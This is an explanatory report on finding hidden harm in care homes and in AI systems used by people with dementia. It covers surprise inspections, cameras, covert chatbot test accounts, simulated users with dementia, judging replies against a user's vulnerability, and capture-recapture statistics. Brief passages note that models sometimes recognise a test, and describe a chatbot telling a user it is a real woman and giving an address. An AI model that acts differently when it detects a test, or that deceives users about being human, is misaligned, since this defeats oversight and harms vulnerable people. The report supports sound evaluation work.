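Inspecting hospitals without warning made no measurable difference in the one large randomised trial. For *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (2017), Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues invited all 30 Danish public hospitals to take part, and 23 agreed. They randomly assigned 12 to an unannounced visit and 11 to an announced one. To preserve the surprise, they gave every hospital a date for a meeting with its managers and let it assume that the inspectors would work there on the two days before. The inspectors did so at the 11 announced hospitals, but arrived about three months early at the other 12.

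At each hospital, a nurse and a doctor spent two days checking departments against 113 indicators, such as whether staff identified patients correctly. The visits produced 16,202 usable ratings. Hospitals fell short of full compliance in 4.0% of ratings on unannounced visits and 3.5% on announced ones. The estimated difference was 0.6 percentage points, and the plausible range ran from 2.5 points more problems on unannounced visits to 1.3 points fewer. The researchers had expected 10% against 5%, and the result rules out a difference that large.

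Ehlers and colleagues acknowledge an important weakness in the trial. The results would stay private and could not affect a hospital's accreditation, so managers who knew the date had little reason to prepare. The trial may therefore have compared hospitals that did not know about the visit with hospitals that knew and did nothing. Ratings within a hospital were also far more alike than the researchers had assumed when planning the trial, so the 16,202 ratings provide less information than the same number of independent ratings would.

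The study closest to care homes is also Dutch. In *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections*, Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben (2013) found only three earlier articles that compared the two kinds of visit. They then had nursing homes inspected twice, first without warning and later with it. The unannounced inspections revealed no more or different risks, but they gave inspectors better insight into the quality of care. Announced visits worked better for assessing how a home was organised. The fixed order makes the comparison hard to interpret, because homes could correct their faults after the first visit and inspectors knew where to look on the second.

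Other evidence favours short notice. *Short-Notice and Unannounced Survey Methods* (Hinchcliff, Glennie and colleagues, 2017) describes an Australian trial in which 20 healthcare organisations and seven general practices got two days' notice of a survey instead of several months. Overall ratings were similar to those from each organisation's last ordinary survey, but more organisations failed to reach the accreditation threshold, mainly because they did worse on clinical standards. This is weaker evidence than the Danish trial because the organisations may have selected themselves, the trial was not randomised, and the two surveys took place at different times.

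A Finnish study of food producers, *Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments*, found a much larger gap. Producers earned the top grade in 50.6% of announced inspections and 37.8% of unannounced ones. They received a C, the second worst of four grades, in 6.5% of announced inspections and 16.2% of unannounced ones. Poor grades for staff's protective clothing were almost eight times as common on unannounced visits. Inspectors may have surprised the producers they already suspected, which would exaggerate the difference. Dairies, however, earned the top grade slightly more often on unannounced visits.

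The results are probably mixed because surprise inspections help only when people have a reason to prepare and something they can quickly put right. A food producer has something to lose from a bad grade, and can easily arrange clean overalls if it knows the date. A Danish hospital in the trial had nothing to lose, and many of its procedures would have taken weeks to change. A care home usually has both a reason to prepare and problems it can fix quickly. Staff can answer call bells promptly for a day and put drinks within reach, but they cannot recruit a night shift at short notice.

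Staff may change how they work once inspectors arrive, even when the visit is unannounced. Hinchcliff and colleagues summarise an American study of 1,984 hospitals, in which Barnett and colleagues compared about 245,000 admissions during unannounced survey weeks with 1.46 million in the three weeks before and after. Patients admitted during the inspections had slightly lower mortality. The hospitals had not chosen the dates, so a change in how staff worked is a plausible explanation. If so, inspectors were seeing somewhat better care than usual. Staff may also be tipped off before a visit, a risk that Hinchcliff and colleagues raise, or guess when it will happen. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has counted how many nursing homes inspectors visited within 15 days of the anniversary of the previous survey. If inspectors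 keep to that pattern, a manager needs to be ready for them for only one month a year.

### What one visit misses

GAO has also examined how much inspections miss. State teams inspect American nursing homes for CMS, the federal Medicare agency. According to GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2008), federal inspectors check the state teams' work by either accompanying them or inspecting the same home again soon afterwards. The repeat inspections reveal what the first team missed or chose not to cite, though they do not test whether surprise makes inspections more effective.

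State nursing home inspectors missed at least one serious deficiency in 15% of the inspections checked between 2002 and 2007, and in nine states the figure was over 25%, according to the trade magazine McKnight's. McKnight's later reported that the national figure fell from nearly 15% in 2007 to just over 12% in 2008. GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2005) had found rates between 8% and 33% in five large states where the number of serious deficiencies had dropped sharply, so part of that apparent improvement may have been due to inspectors finding less.

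The 15% figure is a share of all the homes checked, including those with no serious problem, so it understates the share of serious problems that inspectors missed. If 30 of 100 homes have a serious problem and inspectors overlook it in 15 of them, they have missed half. The repeat surveys can also make the first team look worse than it was if conditions change between visits, and they don't count problems that both teams missed.

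Inspectors missed less serious deficiencies more often. In all but five states, they missed at least one in more than 40% of the surveys checked, according to GAO. The deficiencies they missed most often involved poor care, such as failing to provide enough food and drink or to prevent pressure sores. A resident who can talk might mention these harms to an inspector. Federal observers attributed part of the problem to weak investigative skills and difficulty putting separate pieces of information together, neither of which a surprise visit would fix.

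Inspections also cover little of the year. Ireland's regulator, the Health Information and Quality Authority (HIQA), carried out 840 nursing home inspections in 2024, 84% of them unannounced, according to its *Statement on Nursing Homes*. Ireland had 548 homes, so each received about 1.5 inspections on average. If an inspection lasts ten hours, inspectors are present in the average home for about 15 of the 8,760 hours in a year.

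Whether those hours are enough depends on what the inspectors are looking for. They are very likely to notice a lasting condition, such as call bells that hang out of reach or a wardrobe that blocks a fall sensor, but they can easily miss a brief event. NPR's *Violence repeatedly erupts in dementia care despite warnings, inspections show* (2026) cites researchers who studied ten nursing homes in New York State and estimated that one resident in five is involved in an altercation with another resident each month. In a home of 60, that is 12 people. If each incident involves two of them, there are about six incidents a month, or one for every 80 waking hours. An inspector who stays for eight hours would have roughly a 10% chance of being there for one, even if she could watch every room at once. NPR counted at least 700 federal citations nationwide in the two and a half years since the start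 of 2024 for failing to protect residents from one another. If the New York rate is typical, there were far more altercations than citations, though an altercation does not always mean that a home broke a rule.

In July 2026 CMS announced that, from 8 September, it would give the roughly 12% of American nursing homes it considers lower risk a shorter inspection, with fewer activities and a smaller sample of residents. The Long Term Care Community Coalition (2026), an advocacy group, strongly opposes the change. Concentrating on the worst homes is sensible if the regulator knows which they are, but a smaller sample is more likely to miss harm. If three of a home's 100 residents have been harmed, a random sample of 20 has a 49% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12 has a 32% chance. Any rating that uses self-reported figures could also put the wrong homes in the lower-risk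 group, because some homes with low published fall rates are among those that leave out the most falls.

### What an undercover worker saw in Ireland

In June 2025 the Irish broadcaster RTÉ (2025) showed secretly filmed footage from nursing homes run by Emeis Ireland, the country's largest private provider. Two doctors who specialise in old age called the footage shocking, and experts described some of the care as neglect and abuse. The company apologised and began a review. According to RTÉ, the journalists had spent months reading inspection reports and complaints before they concluded that only undercover filming would show how bad conditions were.

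An inspection in February 2025 found enough for HIQA to move to stop new admissions at one of the homes, The Residence Portlaoise. The restriction took effect on 22 April, but RTÉ reports that the home kept admitting people after that date, while an undercover healthcare assistant was working there. The inspection did not give the public, or perhaps the regulator, the same picture of how staff treated residents as the undercover work did.

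Unlike an inspector, the undercover assistant could be there shift after shift, and her colleagues had no reason to behave differently in front of her. The Journal reported that members of parliament told HIQA its inspectors would probably not have uncovered the same treatment without going undercover themselves. HIQA's officials were unsure whether the law allowed them to do so. They also raised the possibility of more visits outside office hours, which had made up just under a quarter of inspections the year before (Bowers, 2025, *Hiqa made 28 referrals to gardaí over nursing homes in 2024, PAC told*).

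The government then asked for an independent review. Forvis Mazars' *Review of Regulatory Inspection Process* (2026) concluded that HIQA's inspections were effective within its legal remit, but recommended a stronger approach to homes' culture and staff behaviour. HIQA had told parliament in its *Opening Statement Oireachtas Health Committee* (2025) that inspectors pay particular attention to governance and management. Inspectors can assess those from documents and interviews, but are less likely to learn from them how care workers speak to residents who cannot answer.

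The Dutch Health Inspectorate piloted something close to an undercover inspection by sending "mystery guests" into homes for older people. Adams, Paul and colleagues (2015), in *The use of mystery guests by the Dutch Health Inspectorate*, found that the pilot failed to give inspectors a better view of daily care because the inspectors did not use the guests' reports. The guests judged quality and wrote up their findings in ways that did not fit the inspectorate's methods. Adams and colleagues also recommend an ethical analysis before anyone sends in such visitors. Any organisation planning a covert test should decide beforehand who will read the results and which findings would make them act.

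### Watching people who do not speak

An inspector who talks to residents will naturally spend her time with those who answer. Structured observation prevents this by fixing in advance whom she watches and what she records.

The best-known method is Dementia Care Mapping, which Tom Kitwood and Kathleen Bredin developed at the University of Bradford around 1990. A trained observer sits in a shared room, often for several hours, and watches about five people with dementia. Every five minutes, the observer codes what each person is mainly doing, such as eating, talking or sitting withdrawn, and scores their mood and engagement from −5 (great distress) to +5 (great happiness or absorption). The observer also notes when staff belittle or support someone, such as by talking as if the person weren't there or by kneeling down to speak to them.

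English inspectors use a shorter version, the Short Observational Framework for Inspection, which the regulator developed with the same university. They watch up to five people, usually for less than an hour, and record each person's mood, what they are engaged in and how staff treat them.

Keeping separate records for each person is essential. Suppose an hour is divided into 12 five-minute periods, and staff speak to four sociable residents in ten periods each and to a silent woman in one. The average is just over eight periods per resident, and the room would seem friendly at a glance, but the woman's own record shows that nobody spoke to her in 11 of the 12 periods.

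Observers normally stay in shared rooms to protect residents' privacy, so they do not see residents being washed or put to bed, when rough handling and pain are more likely. Mood is also hard to read. A man with his eyes closed may be asleep, bored, sedated or avoiding his neighbour, and scales based on groaning and grimacing agree poorly with what residents say about their own pain. Two observers should sometimes score the same people separately to check that they agree, and somebody who knows the residents should review the scores, because a frown may be a resident's usual expression.

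Observation does not improve care by itself, either. Surr and colleagues (2020) ran a trial in 50 English care homes to test whether training staff in Dementia Care Mapping would reduce residents' agitation. The training did not reduce agitation, and most of the homes that received it did not complete the planned rounds of observation. The trial did not examine how well the method detects harm, but it suggests that an organisation should not count on busy staff to do the observing.

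### Cameras

A camera can record at three in the morning and does not affect staff who have stopped noticing it. People can also compare the footage with what staff wrote.

In British Columbia, Robinovitch and colleagues (2013) analysed video of 227 falls by 130 residents in the shared areas of two care homes. The most common cause was shifting weight wrongly, for example while turning or sitting down, which accounted for 41% of falls. Trips accounted for 21%. Yang and colleagues (2015) then compared footage of 863 falls in two homes with the incident reports that staff had written. The reports often left out what the resident had been doing or why they lost their balance, and when these details were included, they often did not match the video. Staff who arrive after a fall have to guess how it happened, and a resident with dementia may be unable to correct them.

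These studies measure how accurately staff describe falls, but not how many falls staff never report, because the researchers generally learned of a fall from the home before they looked for the footage. Finding unreported falls or rough handling requires someone to watch footage even when nobody has complained. At Muckamore, nobody watched the footage until a father asked.

Watching all of it is impractical, because sixty bedrooms produce 480 hours of video in one eight-hour night. A reviewer could instead watch 200 random five-minute clips in about 17 hours. If mistreatment is visible in 1% of clips, she has an 87% chance of seeing at least one example, but that falls to 18% if it is visible in only 0.1%. Random clips are therefore useful for detecting habits, such as staff routinely ignoring a resident. For rarer harms, it is better to start with a bruise, a resident found on the floor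 or an unanswered alert, and watch the hours before it.

The reviewers should come from outside the home. A manager who reviews her own staff risks losing a worker she cannot replace, and a colleague may fear how others will react on the next shift. Staff also get used to the home's habits and may no longer notice, for example, that every resident is in bed by six. But outsiders may mistake an agreed way of calming a resident for restraint, or miss a sign of fear that his sister would recognise. They need to be able to consult someone who knows the resident and was not on duty.

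The main objection to cameras is that they film people who have not agreed to it, sometimes while they are naked or crying. A resident with severe dementia cannot weigh the risk that a clip will leak. Roommates, visitors and staff also appear in the footage. Several American states let residents or their families put a camera in the bedroom, usually only if any roommate consents. In England and Wales, whoever decides for a person who lacks the capacity to do so must act in that person's best interests and consider whether something less intrusive would work.

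Supporters reply that residents who cannot consent to a camera also cannot report an assault, so an absolute rule protecting their privacy would leave them the least protected from violence. That is a serious argument, but it is much stronger for a camera that runs in one room for two weeks because of unexplained bruises than for permanent filming in 60 bedrooms where nobody suspects anything. A person who cannot consent may still object, for example by turning the camera to the wall or refusing to undress in front of it, and staff should respect that objection.

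### Visiting an AI system in use

People may work harder around a fall sensor when an inspector is in the building, though the sensor itself works the same. Night staff who expect a visit will charge their handsets and answer every alert. Social workers will read AI-written notes more carefully before signing them. A supplier may send an engineer the week before. A surprise visit therefore tests the system together with the people who use and maintain it. It should take place when the system is supposed to matter. For the 60-bed home with the fall detector, that is between the rounds at 11 pm and 6 am.

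| System | What the visitor watches | A test staff do not expect |
|---|---|---|
| Fall detector | Whether handsets are charged and within earshot; how long staff take to reach a room | A volunteer slides to the floor in an empty bedroom |
| Voice assistant | The resident's face, posture and actions when it speaks | The visitor repeats a resident's usual question in the resident's own halting words |
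| Transcription tool | How long the worker spends checking the note, and against what | The visitor lists the needs mentioned in a conversation, then looks for them in the note |
| Decision tool | Whether assessors ever depart from the recommendation, and what happens if they do | The assessor decides one case before seeing the recommendation |

No one appears to have measured how much harm such visits find. The staged fall is the easiest of these tests to score, because the visitor only has to time how long somebody takes to come. One senior person should know about it so that she can call it off in a real emergency. The volunteer should sometimes drop and sometimes slide down slowly, as some residents with dementia do. The home should repeat the test on different nights and in different rooms, because one success proves little. Even if either the sensor or the staff fail one time in five,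 there is still an 11% chance that ten tests will all succeed.

Observation of a resident with a voice assistant should be structured. For example, the observer can score mood and behaviour in the five minutes before the device speaks and the five minutes after. If the resident regularly becomes tense after its reminders, the device is worth examining more closely, even if its log contains only polite and accurate sentences.

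### Test accounts nobody recognises

A visitor can see little of people's private conversations with a chatbot. An organisation can instead open an account in the name of an invented person and record how the system treats that user. Journalists already run similar tests. For example, a Reuters reporter tested the chatbot persona that Thongbue Wongbandue had talked to.

The test is only as good as the disguise. If a deployer's staff can tell that "Mrs Test" is not a real client, they will check her notes with unusual care. A developer can also spot accounts that all come from one office, or that somebody uses only on weekdays between nine and five. The following procedure is a proposal, based on what went wrong with human inspections:

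1. Somebody outside the team that runs the system opens the account the way a real user would, on an ordinary phone or speaker.
2. The invented person gets a full history, with an age, a home, habits and an impairment. At most two or three people know that the account is a test.
3. The conversations extend over several weeks and include evenings and nights, because a system that remembers its users may behave differently as it gets to know them.
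4. Before the first message, the testers write down what would count as a failure and who must act on it. The Dutch mystery guests had no such agreement with the inspectors.
5. The test stops before it uses up anything a real person needs, such as an assessor's visit or a place on a waiting list.
6. Afterwards, somebody removes the invented person from care records and statistics.

Step 5 limits what a tester can do with decision systems. She can submit an invented application to see how many hours the software recommends, but she should not let a nurse travel to assess an applicant who does not exist. If the application would lead to a visit, it is better for the organisation to run it on a copy of the software, provided somebody confirms that the copy is the version in use.

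Hiding the account from people may not be enough. Models sometimes recognise a test, which then resembles an announced inspection.

### Simulated users with dementia

An actor or a nurse can write the invented person's messages convincingly, but not for a thousand conversations. Language models can write that many, and researchers have built some that play a person with dementia, mainly to train carers and develop care technology. Using these models to look for harm in a chatbot extends their original purpose.

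Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DemMA*, built their system in four stages:

1. They wrote profiles of patients, each with a background, a personality and both distant and recent memories. The profiles cover nine forms of dementia, including early and later Alzheimer's disease, and specify which kinds of memory each form tends to damage.
2. Five language-model programs worked together on each conversation. One decided which memories the patient could still reach, one planned the conversation and one wrote the words. Another added labels for movements, facial expressions and sounds, such as fidgeting or sighing. The last checked each turn and sent poor ones back.
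3. Dementia experts reviewed the conversations. The finished collection has 2,709 of them, with about six turns each.
4. The researchers trained one small model on this collection, so that it could produce the plan, the words and the gestures by itself, without the other five programs.

Five clinicians with long experience of dementia then rated the result from 0 to 5. They gave it an average of 3.7 for how faithfully it simulated a patient, compared with 1.8 for a model that had received only the patient's background. Three language models rated the same system higher, with averages between 4.15 and 4.29. Song and colleagues conclude that model judges can rank systems but overestimate how good they are.

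The clinicians found the gestures least convincing. They gave both stages of Alzheimer's disease only 3.0 for authenticity, the lowest score among the nine forms, although Alzheimer's is the most common cause of dementia. Medical students and experts could usually tell from a conversation which form the simulated patient had. This is useful for teaching, but it may also mean the symptoms are more clear-cut than in real life, where many people have more than one form at once.

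Gangaraju, Wung and colleagues (2026), in *An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living*, took a simpler approach and used an existing OpenAI model without training it further. For every turn, they gave it written instructions specifying the stage of Alzheimer's disease, whether the person lives at home or in a facility and for how long, the task (such as brushing teeth), the current and next steps of that task, and the latest part of the conversation. The model replies in one to three sentences, with gestures in brackets.

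Fourteen people with expertise in dementia care played the carer in 18 sessions and rated 112 replies from the simulator for realism, giving an average of about 3.5 to 4 out of 5. The participants chose their own scenarios, and most combinations of task and stage came up in only one session, so the ratings are weak evidence of which situations the simulator handles best.

The criticisms are more informative than the average rating. Participants commented on 20 of the replies, usually the weaker ones. Nine comments were about the task itself, such as a patient planning several steps ahead when someone at that stage would manage only one. Five said the patient was too compliant, five that the patient's abilities did not match the stage, and five that the language was unnatural, often because it was too well formed. Four replies that did not fit the setting received the lowest ratings. In one,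 a resident of an assisted-living home seemed to keep her own medicines, although staff there store them centrally.

A simulated user who agrees too readily will follow bad advice that a real person might have ignored, so the test exaggerates some harms. The same user will rarely become frightened or angry, so the tester rarely sees how the chatbot responds to those emotions. Simulated users' fluent messages also make the test too easy. Wongbandue wrote in garbled fragments, and a chatbot that responds well to clear sentences about memory loss may still not recognise confusion in messages like his.

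Both simulators also play someone talking to a human carer. People may talk quite differently to a machine, or may not know that it is one. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their invented conversations may leave out rare behaviour and do not model how a person declines over time or reacts to medicines. A six-turn conversation cannot show an attachment that grows over three months. If the simulated user and the chatbot under test come from related models, the simulated user may never produce the messages that the chatbot handles worst.

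Expert ratings cannot settle these doubts, because experts judge whether a reply resembles what they expect. A better check would be to mix simulated messages with real ones, from people who agreed to share them, and ask clinicians to identify the simulated ones. Testers could also compare how often simulated and real users repeat a question, change the subject or stop mid-sentence. People with early dementia could try the same scenarios, with a supporter present, and say what the simulation gets wrong.

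Until somebody has done such checks, a failure in testing is stronger evidence than a success. If a chatbot tells a simulated user that it is a real woman and gives an address, the developer knows that it can do this and should fix it, even if the simulated user was unrealistic. If the chatbot passes 100 test conversations, its failure rate with these simulated users could still be about 3%, because a system that fails 3% of the time has roughly a 5% chance of passing all 100. Its failure rate with real people could be higher.

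### Judging the replies

A tester who has collected the chatbot's replies still has to decide which are harmful. Advice to take a brisk walk every evening is harmless for most people but dangerous for a woman who gets lost in her own street. In *Safe for Whom?* (December 2025), Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues measured how much difference it makes if the judge knows who is asking.

The researchers asked three leading models of the time, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions about health and money. The questions were based on Reddit posts and contained no information about the person asking. Professionals with experience in healthcare or financial advice invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, and the researchers chose three at each level for every topic. Highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation, chronic illness or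 difficulty with technology. Another language model, OpenAI's o3, then scored each reply for safety from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once using the client's profile.

When the judge did not see the client's profile, the replies scored about 5 on average, which means "safe". When it saw the profile, its score for the same replies stayed at 5 or rose to 6 for clients of low vulnerability, but fell to 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for the most vulnerable. The pattern was the same for all three models and both subjects.

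The researchers then tested whether users could close the gap by saying more about themselves. They added one, three or five facts to each question, using either the facts people said they would probably mention or those professionals considered most important for safety. The two lists were almost the same. With more facts, the score for the most vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score from a judge who had not seen the profile.

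The main limitation is that the judge was a model, and nobody had compared its scores with those of human experts. Agreement across three chatbots does not help much, because the same judge scored them all. A long list of misfortunes in a client's profile may lead the judge to mark down almost any advice. Testers could check for this by including some replies written by a specialist for that particular client. If the judge gives those a 3 as well, its scores reflect the profile rather than the advice. The clients were also invented and vulnerable in a broad sense, so the study does not give a safety score for people with dementia or aphasia.

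Despite these doubts, whoever judges a reply, in a test or in a log audit, should know about the user's impairment, living situation and medicines. If the judge is a model, clinicians should check it by scoring a sample of the same replies. Users in the second experiment volunteered up to five relevant facts in clear sentences, but a woman who does not know that she has dementia will not mention it. Testers should therefore include conversations in which the simulated user never discloses the impairment and the chatbot has only her behaviour to go on.

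## Estimating how much harm is still missed

Every method misses some harm, so an organisation should use several and compare what they find. *Public Health Surveillance of Fatal Child Maltreatment* (Schnitzer, Covington and colleagues, 2008) examined how three American states count children who die from abuse or neglect. No single data source was adequate, but in each state two sources together contained more than 90% of the deaths the study identified. That percentage leaves out any deaths that appeared in no source, but researchers can estimate how many there are from the overlap between sources.

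### Two lists and their overlap

The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them, release them, and later check how many fish in a second catch are marked. If few are, the pond must hold many fish that nobody has caught.

Suppose families in a group of care homes report 40 incidents in a year, and an audit of records finds 60. Reviewers compare names, dates and events and find 12 incidents on both lists, so the lists contain 88 different incidents (40 + 60 − 12). The audit found 12 of the 40 incidents that families reported, or 30%. If it also found 30% of the incidents that families did not report, its 60 incidents are 30% of the total. The total would then be about 200, and about 112 incidents would be on neither list.

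With small numbers, this simple calculation tends to come out too high. The Chapman formula corrects for that:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, m is the number of incidents on both, and N is the estimated total. In the example, N = 41 × 61/13 − 1, or about 191. About 103 incidents are therefore on neither list, and the two methods together found only 46% of the estimated total. If 30 incidents had been on both lists, the estimate would have been about 80, of which the two methods would have found 70.

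Chance alone makes these estimates very uncertain. The usual 95% confidence interval for the estimate of 191 runs from about 117 to 265, and when two lists barely overlap, the estimate is almost useless. *Epidemiologic characteristics of orthopedic surgical site infections and under-reporting estimation of registries* (Taherpour, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2021) compared two registers of infections after bone and joint surgery in six Tehran hospitals. At one hospital, each register held six infections, with none in common. The formula gives 48 infections there, but a single match would have halved the estimate.

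### How well it has worked in practice

Rey, Gras and colleagues (2022), in *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Frequency*, applied the method to kidney injuries caused by drugs at a French university hospital in the first half of 2019. A review of patient records found 445 injuries, and the national drug-safety database held 36, including 27 that the review had also found. Together, the two sources contained 454 injuries. The estimated total was 593, with an interval from 485 to 702. French health professionals must report these injuries, but only about 6% of the estimated total had reached the database.

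The 36 reports added only nine injuries to the list, but they were needed to work out that the record review had missed about a quarter of the cases, so a short independent list is worth keeping. More than half of the reported injuries were of the worst grade, compared with 18% of those found only in the records. If severe injuries were also easier to find in the records, the two lists overlapped more than they would have by chance, and the estimated total of 593 is too low.

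Researchers can rarely check such an estimate against the truth. *Using capture-recapture methods to better ascertain the incidence of fatal child maltreatment* (Palusci, Wirtz and Covington, 2010) compares its estimates with a separate expert review of child deaths in Michigan in 2000 and 2001. The estimates were based on death certificates, police homicide reports, child protection files and reports by local review teams. The estimate for deaths from physical abuse was 65, and the experts had found 66. For all deaths from maltreatment, including neglect, the estimate was 101, but the experts had found 194.

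The method failed for neglect because all four sources undercounted it. The estimate of 101 looked precise, with an interval of 93 to 110, but it was wrong by almost half. A confidence interval accounts for chance but not for harm that every source tends to miss. Sources tend to undercount missed alerts and needs left out of a care note in the same way, so the estimate for harms of omission is best treated as a minimum.

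### What breaks the estimate

The formula assumes that being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. In a care home, a daughter may mention a fall to a nurse, who writes it in the notes, where the auditor finds it. Suppose this happens with 14 of the 28 incidents that only families had reported. The audit now finds 74 incidents, and 26 are on both lists. The homes still know of 88 incidents, but the estimated total drops from 191 to 113.

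*Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) likens referring people from one list to another to putting some fish from the first net into the second and counting them again. It also found that adding a third list may not help. The study used lists of people in England who had received drug treatment, been arrested for possession or been on probation, which together included 192,551 users of heroin or crack cocaine. Courts and police refer people to treatment, so being on one list can lead to being on another. Four statistical models fitted the data perfectly, but their estimates of the total number of users ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. Choosing among the models requires knowing how people get from one list to another.

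Two other mistakes push the estimate up. An auditor who deliberately picks residents without visitors will find few incidents that families reported, and this small overlap will make the estimate of hidden harm too high. Reviewers may also not realise that "found on floor, Tuesday" and "sore hip, 14 March" describe the same fall. If they overlooked four of the 12 matches in the first example, the estimate would rise from 191 to 277.

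The most serious problem with this estimate for people who cannot complain is that both sources may miss the same person. Neither families nor auditors would notice harm to a woman with no visitors and few records in her file. If residents like her suffered another 60 incidents, the estimate would stay at 191 when the true total was about 250.

Estimating each group separately reduces this error. In the Tehran data, pooling the six hospitals gives 623 infections, but estimating each hospital separately and adding the results gives about 690. Separate estimates also show which groups are missed more often. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* found that under-reporting was 50% higher among people in insecure jobs than among those in standard employment. But no calculation can estimate harm in a group that neither source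 reaches. If both lists are empty for that group, the formula gives 1 × 1/1 − 1 = 0, however many of its members were harmed.

### Making one list a random sample

An organisation can avoid most of these problems by making one of the two lists a random sample. A random sample includes people with no visitors in their true proportion, and nobody's decision to report affects who is in it. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues used this design in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) to count breast cancers that had come back among 1,029 patients in Atlanta.

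Hospitals had correctly reported 64 recurrences. Reviewers then read the records of 200 patients drawn at random and found 31, of which 12 were among the 64. The calculation needs no special formula:

1. Of the 200 patients in the sample, 188 were not among the reported cases.
2. Nineteen of those 188 had a recurrence that nobody had reported, or 10.1%.
3. In the whole group, 965 patients were not among the reported cases, and 10.1% of 965 is about 97.
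4. Adding the 64 reported recurrences gives a total of about 161, compared with 83 that the two sources had found.

The researchers' preferred interval ran from 130 to 204. The Chapman formula gave almost the same total, 159, but a much wider interval, from 120 to 263. Using only the random sample, without the hospitals' reports, would also have given a wider interval than the preferred one.

A care group could do the same with reports from families and staff. It should draw the sample after closing the list of reports, so that being sampled does not change who reports. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) recommends this order for disease testing. Doerfler and colleagues assume that reviewers classify everyone in the sample correctly. Reviewers cannot do that from a file with little information, so somebody has to visit at least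 some of the residents.

### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no harm sets an upper limit on how common harm is likely to be, and larger searches set lower limits. If one conversation in 100 were harmful, the chance of drawing 300 harmless ones at random would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An auditor who finds no harm in 300 randomly drawn conversations can be fairly confident that the rate is below about 1%, but cannot rule out a rate of 0.8%. For n conversations, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

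Testers need more trials to show that a failure rate is low if some of the trials fail. *CORE-RL* (2026), a study of how to certify AI systems that learn by trial and error, calculates that showing with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5% takes 45 trials if none fails, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail.

These limits assume that the reviewer recognises every harm. If she recognises only half, the true rate could still be as high as about 2% even if she finds nothing in 300 conversations. Records can also miss harm even when they are consistent. *Trust but verify*, a study of six male circumcision sites in Zimbabwe, compared the different forms on which staff should have recorded complications. The forms agreed at only one site, where they recorded no complications. Researchers who followed up patients estimated that the six sites had missed about 3,400 complications over three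 years (plausible range about 1,500 to 8,100).

A test result with no failures also means less when the harm is rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test of 520 prompts, a common size for AI safety tests. A system that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of passing, and one that does so once in 2,000 has a 77% chance, so a pass does little to show which of the two systems was tested.

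Kaur argues that making a test better at telling unsafe systems from safe ones helps more than making it longer. When a harm occurs once in 1,000 ordinary prompts, one run of a procedure that exposes 90% of unsafe systems and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones provides as much evidence as about 4,400 of those prompts. Similarly, staging a fall under a sensor is an efficient test because nobody has to wait for a resident to fall.

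An auditor may also want to know how likely the next case is to reveal a new kind of harm. The classic estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, divides the number of kinds of harm seen exactly once by the number of cases. If six kinds of harm each appear exactly once in 300 conversations, the next conversation has about a 2% chance (6/300) of containing a new kind.

Testers tend to check such figures repeatedly and stop when the figures look good, which makes the result too optimistic. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, provide an upper limit that stays valid however often testers check. They tried it on records of AI coding assistants, so nobody yet knows how it performs on conversations with people who have dementia.

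### Sampling enough people who cannot complain

An average over all users can hide a high rate of harm in a small group. If people who cannot complain are 2% of a chatbot's users, a random sample of 1,000 users contains about 20 of them. If none of those 20 were harmed, the rate of harm in the group could still be as high as about 14% (1 − 0.05^(1/20), at 95% confidence). Finding no harm in the whole sample limits the overall rate to about 0.3%, which is consistent with a 14% rate in the small group because 14% of 2% is 0.28%. A developer could therefore accurately report that harm affects fewer than one in 300 users even if it affects one in seven of those who cannot complain.

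Lowering the limit for this group to 1% requires checking about 300 of its members, and a random sample would need 15,000 users to include that many. Oversampling, which means choosing more people from a group than its share of the population, takes far less work. An auditor could pick 300 people who cannot complain and 700 others, and read no more logs than before.

The auditor must then weight the results when calculating an overall rate. Suppose she finds harm to 15 of the 300 (5%) and seven of the 700 (1%). The overall rate is 0.02 × 5% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 1.1%. Dividing 22 by 1,000 would give 2.2%, about twice the weighted rate.

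A chatbot company usually has no list of the users who cannot complain, but it has three imperfect ways to find more of them:

- **Through organisations that know them.** Care homes, day centres and disability charities can provide a sample of the people they support, with permission from each person or from whoever may lawfully decide for them. This leaves out people who live alone without any service.
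- **Through volunteers.** Memory clinics and stroke groups can invite people to share their logs. Those who accept probably have more support than average, so the rate of harm among them may be too low.
- **Through behaviour.** The company can sample more heavily from users who show clues such as repeated questions or confusion about the date.

Software that is much too inaccurate to diagnose anyone can still help an auditor choose a better sample. In the earlier example, 14% of the users it flagged had dementia, compared with 2% of all users. On a larger service with the same proportions, an auditor who wanted a sample that included 300 people with dementia would need about 2,100 flagged users, or 15,000 users chosen at random. The auditor must also sample some unflagged users, because the software missed one in five of the people with dementia.

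She would still not know which of the flagged users had dementia. Her rate would cover all flagged users, and could be much lower than the rate among those with dementia. To estimate the two rates separately, she would need some users to agree to a dementia assessment.

### Asking a question that has a denominator

A count of harms becomes a rate only when somebody divides it by the number of occasions on which harm could have happened. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, propose that monitoring should begin with a question of the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" The letters stand for:

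- Subject, the people or systems at risk;
- Opportunity, what exposes them to the harm;
- Risk event, the harm to count;
- Timeframe, the period in which to count it.

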